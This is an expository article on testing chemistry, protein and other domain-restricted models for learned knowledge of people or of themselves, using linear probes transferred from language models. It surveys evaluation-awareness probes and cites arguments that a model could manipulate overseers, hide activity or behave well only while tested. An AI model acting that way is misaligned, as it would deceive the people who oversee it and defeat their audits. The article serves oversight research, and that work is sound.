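# Testing scientific AI models for knowledge of people or of themselves with probes built from text

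## Why one would check a scientific model for knowledge of people, and how the check would work

A domain-restricted model is an AI model that its developers train only on data from a technical field, such as molecules or physical simulations, with the aim of keeping other knowledge out. Some proposals for safe AI rely on such models. Suppose the developers of a model trained on a billion molecules and no English want to know whether it has learned anything about people or about itself. They cannot ask it, because it has no language in which to answer. It may have learned something about people, because chemists decided which molecules to make and which to record, and those decisions may have left patterns in the data that a large enough model would pick up.

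A human model, here, is an AI system's representation of people's behaviour, beliefs, goals or judgements. A self-model is its representation of itself, its training or its situation. Leakage is knowledge of people or of itself that a domain-restricted model picks up from its technical data.

One possible test for leakage starts in a language model, where concepts to do with people are comparatively easy to find. Researchers would build detectors for those concepts, translate the detectors into the scientific model, and see whether they respond to anything. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure, so any judgement of it has to rely on research into the separate steps, most of it written for other purposes.

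### Reasons for keeping people out of a model

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, made the case for AI that does without knowledge of people. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Their subject was artificial general intelligence, and their complaint was that nearly all practical safety research had human modelling built into it, since it had systems learn from human approval, human choices or human feedback. (They used "human model" mainly for models of human values and human thinking, which is somewhat narrower than the sense above.)

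Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry is about audits. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and the people who inspect the design before construction think it looks good. If the system has a model of transport but not of its judges, their good impression is fair evidence of a good design. If it also has a model of what people approve of, part of that impression may come from fitting the design to the judges, who have no independent way to tell how much. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the course material, where the higher the score, the less it shows about the student's knowledge of the subject.

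Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. When developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they are selecting for designs that pass their checks. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the optimisation inside the system, because it acts between versions and happens less often.

The next concern is that an ordinary programming mistake could make a system pursue the wrong objective, for example one with its sign reversed. Reversing an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, would probably not direct the system against anybody, but reversing one that encodes what people value would make it pursue exactly what they least want. On this argument, the worst outcomes depend on information about human preferences, so a system without that information is less likely to produce them by accident.

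Knowledge of people also helps a system manipulate them. A good psychological model makes it easier to find the security hole that an engineer will overlook, hide an activity from an overseer, or persuade the overseer to go along with it. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses the model against them. They give two further reasons for concern: a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and modelling agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they think this second effect is small.

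A model's knowledge of itself raises a corresponding worry. A model that represents its own situation may recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

Later in the same essay, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem independent of people carry some trace of the motives behind them. A transit network serves human passengers, so the task of designing one can hardly be specified without them, and a collection of abstract puzzles still contains information about whoever designed the puzzles. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (2025) reports that signals of individual chemists' style confound the prediction of drug activity, which suggests that chemical data carry such traces too. The essay also treats human modelling as close to an all-or-nothing choice, to be done very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. Developers who choose to do none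 therefore need a way to check how much their models still do.

STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, turns the idea into a training plan. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internals, to ensure that it does not reason about anything else. A system without complex models of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people. The plan has weak points, several of them noted in the original proposal. A model that stays within technical problems could still create another model that does not. A system confined to those problems may be worth much less than a general one, and it could not help with research on aligning AI to people, since that work requires reasoning about people. Because the plan does not rely on restricted data alone, developers would also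 have to inspect the model's internals, and the test for leakage is one possible way to do so.

Other safety researchers want AI that does model people. *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI without goals of its own, describes a predictive model of everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". Testing such a model for leakage would have no purpose. Researchers also dispute whether leaving human models out makes AI safer overall.

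### Activations, layers and probes

Looking inside a model means examining the numbers it computes. Chemical language models, for example, take molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses for branches and digits for the points where a ring closes, so benzene becomes c1ccccc1. The model splits this string into small pieces and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the input, typically hundreds or thousands, called activations. Any information the model has extracted about the molecule by that layer must be contained in them.

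Different layers of a model track different features. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) decomposed the activations of MolFormer, a chemical language model, into components. They found many components in the early layers that track a symbol's position in the string. Components that respond to an atom as part of a particular chemical group were more typical of later layers. An audit of only one layer could therefore miss information held in another.

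The standard instrument for reading a concept out of activations is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a general tool. A linear probe is a very simple classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns a score. With two activations, h₁ and h₂, the score is

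score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability that the concept is present. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and the model itself does not change in the process. Alain and Bengio liken probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

Suppose the concept is the phenol group, an oxygen-hydrogen pair attached to a benzene-type ring. The table gives four real molecules with invented activations, and a probe with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1.

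| Molecule | SMILES | Phenol group? | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenol | Oc1ccccc1 | yes | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 4-Methylphenol | Cc1ccc(O)cc1 | yes | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Cyclohexanol | OC1CCCCC1 | no | (1.5, 1) | 1 |
| Benzene | c1ccccc1 | no | (0, 1) | −2 |

The usual measure of how well a probe separates the two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Here there are four pairs of one positive and one negative. Phenol scores above both negatives, while 4-methylphenol scores above benzene but below cyclohexanol. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on the measure, illustrates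 a value of 1 with a spam filter that always rates a spam email as more likely to be spam than a legitimate one.

Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) fitted such probes in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, one for each of 78 molecular substructures at every layer of eight models trained on molecule strings. They also fitted them in six untrained networks of the same designs, with random weights. They scored the probes by macro-F1, another measure of classification quality, rather than AUROC. Training made a substantial difference to the scores in all eight models for phenol groups, carboxylic acids and ketones, but much less for rings. Probes could detect rings even from the first layer of an untrained network, probably because SMILES writes the atoms of aromatic rings, such as benzene, in lower-case letters and most other atoms in capitals, so the probes could rely on the spelling.

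Alain and Bengio had found the same effect in a small image classifier for handwritten digits, where passing the images through random, untrained layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. So a high score does not by itself show that a model has learned the concept. The model must first be compared with an untrained copy. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) includes this comparison in its measure by reporting how far each probe improves on a randomly initialised network.

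Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a probe that finds nothing shows only that the concept is not available in simple form at that layer. A layer can rearrange or lose the information about the input that it receives from earlier layers, but it cannot add to it. A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use that information, which changes from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The printout holds at least as much information, but nobody would quickly recognise the lion from it.

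### Models that have read text and models that have not

The term "chemistry model" covers systems that need very different checks. MolFormer, for example, was trained on no text. According to Kenneth and colleagues, the full version learned from strings representing 1.1 billion compounds in the public databases ZINC15 and PubChem, and the version open to outside researchers learned from 10% of those strings. Any knowledge of people that MolFormer may have must therefore have come from the molecules.

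TxGemma is a chemistry model of the other type. *TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind made this family of models for drug development by further training Gemma-2, a general language model. The TxGemma-Chat versions were further trained on 30% therapeutic data and 70% general instructions. Scientists can discuss a molecule with them in ordinary English, so a researcher can also ask them questions to test whether they know about people. The TxGemma-Predict versions were further trained only on the therapeutic data, which limits their conversation. They still accept English sentences as input, so a researcher could fit a probe for a human concept directly on their activations.

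Several other systems are also built on language models. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, which was built from the general language model Mistral-Small-24B and trained on 640,730 chemistry problems. It reasons in English before it answers with a molecule. Makers of general-purpose AI are also interested in the field. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* (November 2026) introduced a benchmark of how well AI models read molecular structures, interpret experimental results and choose the next compounds to test. Systems built on a language model have been trained on a lot of text about people before they see any chemistry problem, so there is no point in looking for leakage in them, and the indirect procedure is meant for models like MolFormer.

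### The audit in five steps

Researchers build the probes in a language model, called the source model. The scientific model under audit is called the target model.

1. The auditors choose the concepts to look for and decide what counts as an instance of each. One about people might be "this passage concerns what somebody believes", and one about the system might be "this passage concerns an AI model under test".

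2. They collect passages of text with and without the concept, run them through the source model, record the activations at some layer and fit a linear probe. The result is a text-derived probe.

3. They gather shared inputs, meaning items that both models can process. For MolFormer these would be molecules in SMILES, which a language model can read as ordinary characters. Each molecule goes through both models and yields a pair of activation lists. On these pairs the auditors fit an alignment map, a function (usually linear plus a constant) that predicts one model's activations from the other's.

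4. They carry the text-derived probe through the alignment map. When both are linear, they combine into a single set of weights on the target model's activations. This is the transferred probe, and it has the same form as the phenol probe above.

5. They run the transferred probe on the target model's own data, that is, on molecules, and examine whether and where it responds.

The check goes through a language model because probes need labeled examples. Karnysheva and colleagues could fit phenol probes directly, since standard chemistry software detects whether a molecule contains a phenol group. No software detects whether a molecule has to do with somebody's beliefs, and it is not obvious what such a label would mean. People can label concepts of that sort with some confidence only in text, which a text-free model cannot process.

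The detour relies on an assumption in the third step. The alignment map is fitted only on molecules, so it captures how the two models correspond on chemistry. The fourth step then uses the map to transfer a concept that has no evident place in chemistry. The map may be accurate for every molecule in the sample and still be wrong for the combination of activations that the human concept depends on.

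In the fifth step, a transferred probe returns a score for every molecule, whether or not the target model represents the concept, so the scores need a comparison before they can be interpreted. Auditors could put an untrained copy of the target model through the same steps, as in the work on substructures, or transfer probes for concepts that nobody expects to find in molecules, such as the rules of cricket. To compute an AUROC, they would also need molecules that differ in some known human respect, such as which laboratory made them. Flat scores could mean that the target model lacks the concept or that the transfer failed.

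## What would count as knowledge of people or of itself in a scientific model

The first step of the audit is to choose the concepts to look for, and "knowledge of people" can mean very different things. A laboratory's habits may show in the molecules it makes. A model may also be able to work out what a chemist wants and how to mislead her, which would be far more dangerous and would take much stronger evidence to establish. It is useful to separate four grades:

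1. A trace in the data: the training data carry information about people, whether or not a model picks it up.
2. A readable variable: a probe can recover some fact about people from the model's activations.
3. A used variable: the model's predictions depend on that fact, so changing it inside the model changes the output.
4. A model of agents: the model represents people as having beliefs and goals, and predicts their actions from them.

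Suppose a laboratory often adds fluorine atoms to its molecules. The frequent fluorine is a trace of the laboratory. If a probe can identify the laboratory from the model's activations for a molecule, the laboratory is a readable variable. If the model predicts that the molecule binds to a certain protein because this laboratory usually works on that protein, the laboratory is also a used variable. A model of agents would represent that the chemists want a drug that the liver breaks down slowly and believe fluorine will help.

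A trace in the data is not enough for leakage, since a model can ignore much of its data. Beyond a trace, the danger depends on the variable's content as well as its grade. The manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant fear would be easiest for a system with a model of agents, but their worry about audits applies even without one. One of their examples of a human model is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. This predictor could be a single score that represents no beliefs or goals, and a system could still use it to fit its designs to the people judging them. Auditors therefore have to check whether each variable they find concerns what people approve of, overlook or want.

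### Human biology and people as agents

A drug model should learn about human bodies. *CPE-Pro* (Gou, Ge and colleagues, 2024), a study of protein structures, used the human enzyme cytochrome P450 2C9 as a test case. This enzyme breaks down drugs that include anti-inflammatories and anticoagulants. A model that predicts which molecules the enzyme breaks down has learned something about human bodies, as its developers want. It has learned nothing about what anyone believes, and the knowledge would not help it find a fault that an engineer will overlook. An audit that counted this knowledge as leakage would fail every useful drug model.

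Knowledge of human biology can be dangerous in other ways. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous could help someone make a poison. That danger comes from the person who uses the model, and it would remain even if the model had no knowledge of people as agents.

Some cases are borderline. A model that predicts which molecules make people drowsy has learned something about behaviour, but it concerns how the body responds to a chemical, not why people act as they do. A model trained on side-effect reports is harder to classify. These reports depend on what patients notice and what doctors think is worth reporting, so the model could learn something about people's judgements as well as pharmacology. Auditors would have to decide how to treat such cases before labelling any examples.

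### Chemists' habits in published molecules

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (December 2025), Andrew Blevins and Ian Quigley provide direct evidence that chemical data contains a trace of people. They asked whether a program can identify who made a molecule. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people around it.

Blevins and Quigley linked molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity, to the researchers who reported them. They kept 1,815 researchers, each with more than 600 molecules and more than 30 papers. They described every molecule by a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that records which small fragments it contains. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on these fingerprints to give a probability for each researcher.

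Chemists often publish series of closely related molecules, so a random division into training and test data would make the task too easy. Blevins and Quigley used a scaffold split, which keeps all molecules with the same core ring structure on the same side. The classifier's first choice was one of the source paper's authors for 27% of the test molecules, and one of its first five choices was correct for 60%. A dummy model that used only how often each author occurs reached 0.03% and 0.15%. Some authors were much easier to recognise than others. One group makes large ring-shaped molecules from unusual amino acids, and the classifier put the right name first for 75.5% of its test molecules. When Blevins and Quigley fitted a separate classifier for each author, some performed close to chance.

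The author names represent laboratories more than individual chemists. A paper may list many people, including biologists who made none of the molecules, and Blevins and Quigley treat each name as a proxy for a laboratory or its head. They also identify authors by surname and initials, so a common name may cover several people.

In a second experiment, they trained a model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. This model received the 1,815 author probabilities from the first classifier and a code for the protein, but no fingerprint. They compared it with models of the same type that received other inputs, and the table gives the means and standard deviations over five scaffold splits. Average precision measures how well a model places the active molecules at the top of its list. Random guessing scores about the share of active molecules, here roughly 0.25.

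| Input to the activity model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 ± 0.036 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 ± 0.043 | 0.288 ± 0.079 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 ± 0.064 | 0.399 ± 0.107 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 ± 0.067 | 0.430 ± 0.107 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 ± 0.065 | 0.415 ± 0.111 |

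The difference between 0.652 and 0.656 is far smaller than the variation between splits, so these figures are not evidence that either input is better. Both values are also modest, so the author probabilities match a fairly weak predictor. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can get much of its apparent skill on this benchmark by learning which laboratories work on which proteins.

Another of their results weakens that conclusion. The author probabilities are computed from the molecule's structure, so they may still contain structural information. Blevins and Quigley used simple linear classifiers to predict individual fingerprint entries from the author probabilities, and the median AUROC was around 0.9. The activity model therefore had considerable indirect access to structure, and it may have relied on that rather than on anything to do with chemists. Blevins and Quigley take the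 overlap as a sign that published drug molecules occupy a narrow range of laboratory styles. To separate the two explanations, one could replace the authors with 1,815 groups of structurally similar molecules, formed without regard to who made them. If the group probabilities predicted activity equally well, the author labels would have added nothing.

The study establishes a strong trace. It also suggests that using the trace would improve a model's predictions, which matters because training rewards whatever improves them. Kumar and Garrabrant had raised the general possibility that modelling people is the best way to perform well at some tasks. But the experiment used boosted trees on fingerprints and did not examine the activations of a large scientific model. It cannot show that a molecule's author is a readable variable in MolFormer, for example, which also learned from other databases.

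Blevins and Quigley write of models that infer chemists' goals, but their activity model could produce the reported results from a correlation between names and proteins, without representing a goal. To find evidence that a model represents goals, researchers would need a case in which habit and goal lead to different predictions. For example, the fluorine laboratory might move to a new core structure on which fluorine did nothing to slow breakdown in the liver. A model of the laboratory's habits would still predict fluorine, while a model of its goals would predict some other change that slows breakdown.

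A variable that identifies a laboratory has little to do with manipulation, but it could matter for audits if that laboratory's chemists judge the model's output. A model that has learned which molecules the chemists tend to make could propose molecules that suit their preferences, and they might then rate those molecules highly for reasons unrelated to whether the molecules work.

### Variables about people inside trained models

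Researchers have looked for similar signals inside pathology models, which learn from microscope images of tissue. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer. They fitted a linear classifier, much like a probe, to the list of numbers each model computes to describe an image. For Phikon-v2, the classifier correctly identified the medical centre for 99.3% of the images, but the type of cancer for only 83%.

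The medical centre can thus be read from these models. Stain colour differs between centres and is visible in the image, so an untrained network might also identify the centre quite well. The signal also causes mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by the most similar images in the collection and examined the cases where this gave the wrong type of cancer. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of the misleading images would have come from the same centre as the image being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading images did.

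Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether a diagnosis can come to depend on the centre. They trained classifiers on top of six pathology models, using slides from two centres at a time. They varied the link between centre and diagnosis in the training slides, from none to each diagnosis coming from only one centre. The test slides never had such a link. Accuracy generally fell as the link in the training slides grew stronger, which indicates that the classifiers were relying on the centre. This makes the centre a used variable, although the use arose in the classifiers, because the pathology models stayed fixed. A standard statistical correction for differences between centres did not reliably help, and it lowered the combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations.

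A medical centre is not a person, however. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining procedures, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as sources of the differences. Surgical technique is at least a habit of people, but a model can tell which scanner produced an image without knowing anything about what a pathologist would overlook. The finding is indirectly relevant to the audit because it shows that models pick up the circumstances in which people collected the data, even when the developers did not intend it.

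Skill at chess is a variable that describes people more closely. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models only on the written records of 16 million human games, to predict the next character. The records look like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and contain no prose and no player ratings. Karvonen then fitted a linear probe to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe reached 90.5% accuracy on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights.

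Karvonen also tested whether the model uses this information. Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, then added the difference between the averages to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played. The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. The larger model won 69.6% of its games without any change, 72.3% with the difference added and 11.9% with it subtracted. The model therefore appears to use information about player skill, though the change to its activations may have affected other things as well. When Karvonen used a similar method to delete one pawn from the model's internal record of the board, the other pawns also became less distinct.

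The result shows that a model can learn about people from technical records alone, but a molecule model may not do the same. A chess record is a series of human choices, and knowing the players' strength helps to predict each one. A database of molecules mostly records the results of choices, so representing the people behind them probably helps a model less.

Maia-2, another chess model, comes closer to representing people as agents. Its developers built it to predict human moves, including mistakes, and the player's rating is one of its inputs, so it does not have to infer skill. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where the model predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ratings. They fitted probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and found an average accuracy of about 96% that hardly changed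 with the rating. So even when the model predicts a weak player's mistake, its activations encode the threat that the predicted move fails to address.

Predicting what people will overlook, even only in chess, is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant fear. The result could mean that Maia-2 represents a player who does not see the threat. A simpler explanation, similar to the one Jiao and colleagues favour, is that a low rating gives the threat less weight in the choice of move. When they retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, the share of best moves in the lowest rating group rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Neither experiment tested whether Maia-2 represents what the player believes about the board or plans to do next. Maia-2 is best placed between using a variable and having a model of agents.

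### Self-knowledge in a model without language

The same grades can apply to a model's knowledge of itself. Data can carry traces of AI systems, a probe may be able to read a fact about the model from its activations, and the model may use that fact. At the highest grade, the model would represent itself as a system that people have trained and now test or use.

Protein data contain clear traces of AI. Protein models learn from structures that scientists measured and structures that programs such as AlphaFold2 predicted. Gou and colleagues took about 32,000 measured structures, had three programs predict the same proteins, and trained a classifier to recognise the origin of each structure. It separated measured structures from AlphaFold2 predictions with 98.5% accuracy. With all three programs included, its accuracy was 97.2%.

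The differences it detects are small. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, compared measured and predicted structures of the same proteins and found an average deviation of about 0.2 ångström, well below the length of a chemical bond. But the angles and bond lengths vary less in the predictions than in the measurements.

Gou and colleagues designed their classifier for this purpose, so its accuracy shows that the data contain a trace, not that an existing scientific model has a variable for it. They also tested whether SaProt, a general protein language model, could tell measured structures from AlphaFold2 ones, and the better of two versions reached 75.8%. They attribute the lower score to SaProt's input, which is a sequence of symbols rather than the full geometry. A trace that a specialised detector finds easily may be much fainter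 in a model that receives the data in another form.

Models can depend on such a trace without representing where it comes from. Tan and colleagues trained four models to predict a protein's amino acid sequence from the shape of its backbone, and tested them on measured structures. One of them, PiFold, recovered 43.76% of the amino acids after training on measured structures and 17.16% after training on structures predicted by AlphaFold2. The other three also did worse after training on predicted structures. Evidently the models had adapted to regularities in AlphaFold2's output. But a model that receives only predicted structures can't learn that they differ from measured ones, because it has nothing to compare them with.

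The effect may be smaller in other tasks. *A Standardized Benchmark for Multilabel Antimicrobial Peptide Classification* (2025) reports a loss of only 1.5 percentage points when predicted structures replaced measured ones in training. This is weak evidence, because only 2.5% of the peptides in the dataset had measured structures, so the replacement changed little of the data.

Keeping these traces out of the training data would be difficult. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a model trained on measured structures, AlphaFold predictions and synthetic protein pairs. (The model takes instructions in English, so it is not domain-restricted.) Even measured structures have some machine influence. According to *The opportunities and challenges posed by the new generation*, an article on protein structure predictors, scientists routinely use predicted structures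 to help interpret their experimental data.

A trace of AlphaFold2 is information about another system. It would become information about the model itself only if developers put the model's own output back into its training data. Such a trace could still help a model recognise a test. If auditors test the model with machine-generated structures and it normally receives measured ones, it could use the difference to tell the two situations apart.

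An estimate of the model's own error is a more direct kind of self-knowledge, and protein predictors are designed to produce one. With each structure they output a confidence score called pLDDT, which has a maximum of 100. In Gou and colleagues' data, the average score was 92.4 for AlphaFold2, 82.7 for OmegaFold and 76.2 for ESMFold. The score is at least readable, since the model outputs it, but the model may derive it from features of the protein without representing itself as the source of the errors. Confidence scores are also not always reliable. *Predictomes, a classifier-curated database of AlphaFold-modeled protein-protein interactions* (Schmid and Walter, 2025) reports that the standard confidence measures of AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for groups of proteins, do not reliably separate real interactions from false ones. Schmid and Walter trained a separate classifier to do this.

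An error estimate is mainly useful to the people who rely on the model. It would become a concern if the model could also identify which of its errors its overseers could detect, and that would require knowledge of people.

A probe could probably separate training from use in many scientific models just by detecting a difference in input format. Gou and colleagues trained a small language model on strings that describe the shapes of proteins, hiding up to a quarter of the symbols for the model to fill in. When researchers later use such a model, they give it complete strings. A probe would only have to register whether symbols were missing, so its success would be no evidence that the model represents its own situation. A variable that separated tests from ordinary use when the inputs had the same format would be more worrying, especially if the model's answers changed with it.

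A model's answers can also change in a test even if it has no self-knowledge. Karvonen started some of the chess models' games after 20 random moves. The larger model's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and adding the skill difference to its activations raised it to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that, after so many random moves, the model predicts the play of weak players. Tests using only such boards would have underestimated its ability. A variable about people apparently caused the drop, and a search for representations of "being tested" would not have found it.

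To represent itself as a system, a model would need to represent its errors, its training and its present situation as facts about one thing, so that a sign of a test, for example, changed what it expected to happen to that thing. This grade matters most for the worry that a model will behave well only until a test ends. A molecule model has little material from which to learn it, since SMILES strings do not describe neural networks. Its own earlier proposals could provide some, if chemists made the molecules and later versions of the model learned from the results. The easiest thing to learn from them would be that certain molecules share a style, as molecules from one laboratory do, but the style would not identify the model as their source.

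## How probes for people and for the self are built in language models

In a language model, it is fairly easy to build a high-scoring probe for people's beliefs or for the system's view of its own situation, but much harder to establish what the probe responds to. If a probe for "people" responds to words about school and pensions, the alignment map will transfer that error to the scientific model, where it will be much harder to notice.

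### From contrasting texts to a direction

Researchers begin with texts that differ in the concept being probed and, ideally, in nothing else. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of 16 prompt pairs. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as ordinary use and the other as an evaluation.

A language model computes a separate list of activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of one, so researchers also have to choose which tokens to probe. Many use the last token, because by then the model has processed everything before it. Others average the activations over all tokens. In five of the six models in that study, last-token probes worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, these probes performed near chance in all but the first few layers.

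The simplest way to fit a probe is to subtract one average from another. Let aᵢ⁺ be the list of activations for the text with the concept in pair i, and aᵢ⁻ the list for the text without it. With n pairs, the mean difference is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Researchers usually scale v to length 1 and call it a direction, because one can picture it as an arrow through the space of possible activations. The entries of v are the probe's weights. For the four molecules in the earlier phenol example, the average activations are (1.5, 1) with the group and (0.75, 1) without it. The difference is (0.75, 0), so this probe would give the second activation a weight of 0.

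The main alternative is the logistic probe, which converts the weighted score w·a + b into a probability with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

The fitting procedure adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), so confident mistakes cost the most.

Mean-difference and logistic probes are prone to different errors. A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, such as length, politeness or layout. It also does not account for how much an activation varies. Suppose one activation averages 2 units higher in texts with the concept but varies widely, while another averages only 0.5 higher but barely varies. The mean difference gives the first activation four times the weight of the second. A logistic probe would rely mostly on the second, because it separates the texts more reliably. This usually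 makes the logistic probe more accurate on texts like those it was fitted on, but it can also rely on a tiny cue, such as a colon, that happens to divide the labels. When there are more activations than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and measure accuracy on texts not used for fitting.

Held-out texts from the same collection are a weak test of a probe, because they share accidental features with the texts used to build it. A better test uses texts of a different kind, source and format.

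### Probes for users and for characters in stories

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, fitted logistic probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They generated between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations per attribute by instructing two language models to play a certain kind of user and make the attribute show. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot starts to state the attribute, and fitted the probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations at the last token of that sentence. The best accuracy on held-out conversations was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

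Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot has an internal model of its user. To test a simpler explanation, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters in the text. The classifier used no language model but reached 92% to 98% accuracy, and the accuracy of each of the four probes fell within the classifier's margin of error. Garg then trained the classifier on conversations written by one of the two language models and tested it on the other's. Its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text. LLaMa2Chat may still represent its users, but these conversations can't show that it does, because the models that wrote them were instructed to put the answer into the wording.

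Later work extended the method but did not settle this question. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, fitted on 442 to 1,282 user introductions per attribute, each ending with a similar unfinished sentence.

Probes for beliefs are better designed. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories in which something changes and the main character either notices or does not. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement about what had changed, such as the milk in the pitcher, and fitted separate probes for whether the main character would believe the statement and whether it was true.

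| Noor sees the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | Noor believes it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

Neither the sentence about seeing nor the kind of milk predicts Noor's belief by itself, because each goes with "yes" half the time. A probe that responds to single words should therefore stay at chance. Zhu and colleagues fitted probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads were at chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

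This is good evidence that the model combines what happened with what the character saw. But it could do so without much of a theory of minds, since a rule such as "use the latest fact if the story says she saw it, and otherwise the earlier one" would produce the same labels. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for models that also process video, in which many attention heads encoded what a character in a simple grid world believed.

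### Probes for being under test

The best-studied probes for a self-model test whether a system represents its current input as a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built one in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same question, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and differ only in the answer given. The researchers balanced the answer letters so that the probe could not succeed by detecting "A" or "B". In their published example, however, the answer that indicates a test is also "Yes", so the probe's direction may partly track agreement.

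They tested this mean-difference probe on a different set of prompts, labelled as coming from testing or from deployment (ordinary use). Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. This somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because they chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts. They also noticed that the prompts the probe classed as tests often had more structure or formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to open models of different sizes, so a flaw in the contrast would affect its results too.

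Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of a prompt from its purpose. Devbunova collected benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, rewrote some of the requests as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of a dialogue-reasoning test as evaluation prompts in a casual format. Devbunova fit one probe in the standard way, on only the original benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and a second, "paired" probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

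| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark rather than its style of language. Rewriting the ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's output.

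Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the context, but it could instead have learned to recognise the four collections of prompts, since its training and test prompts both came from them. The casual evaluation prompts are particularly doubtful evidence, because the first line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test.

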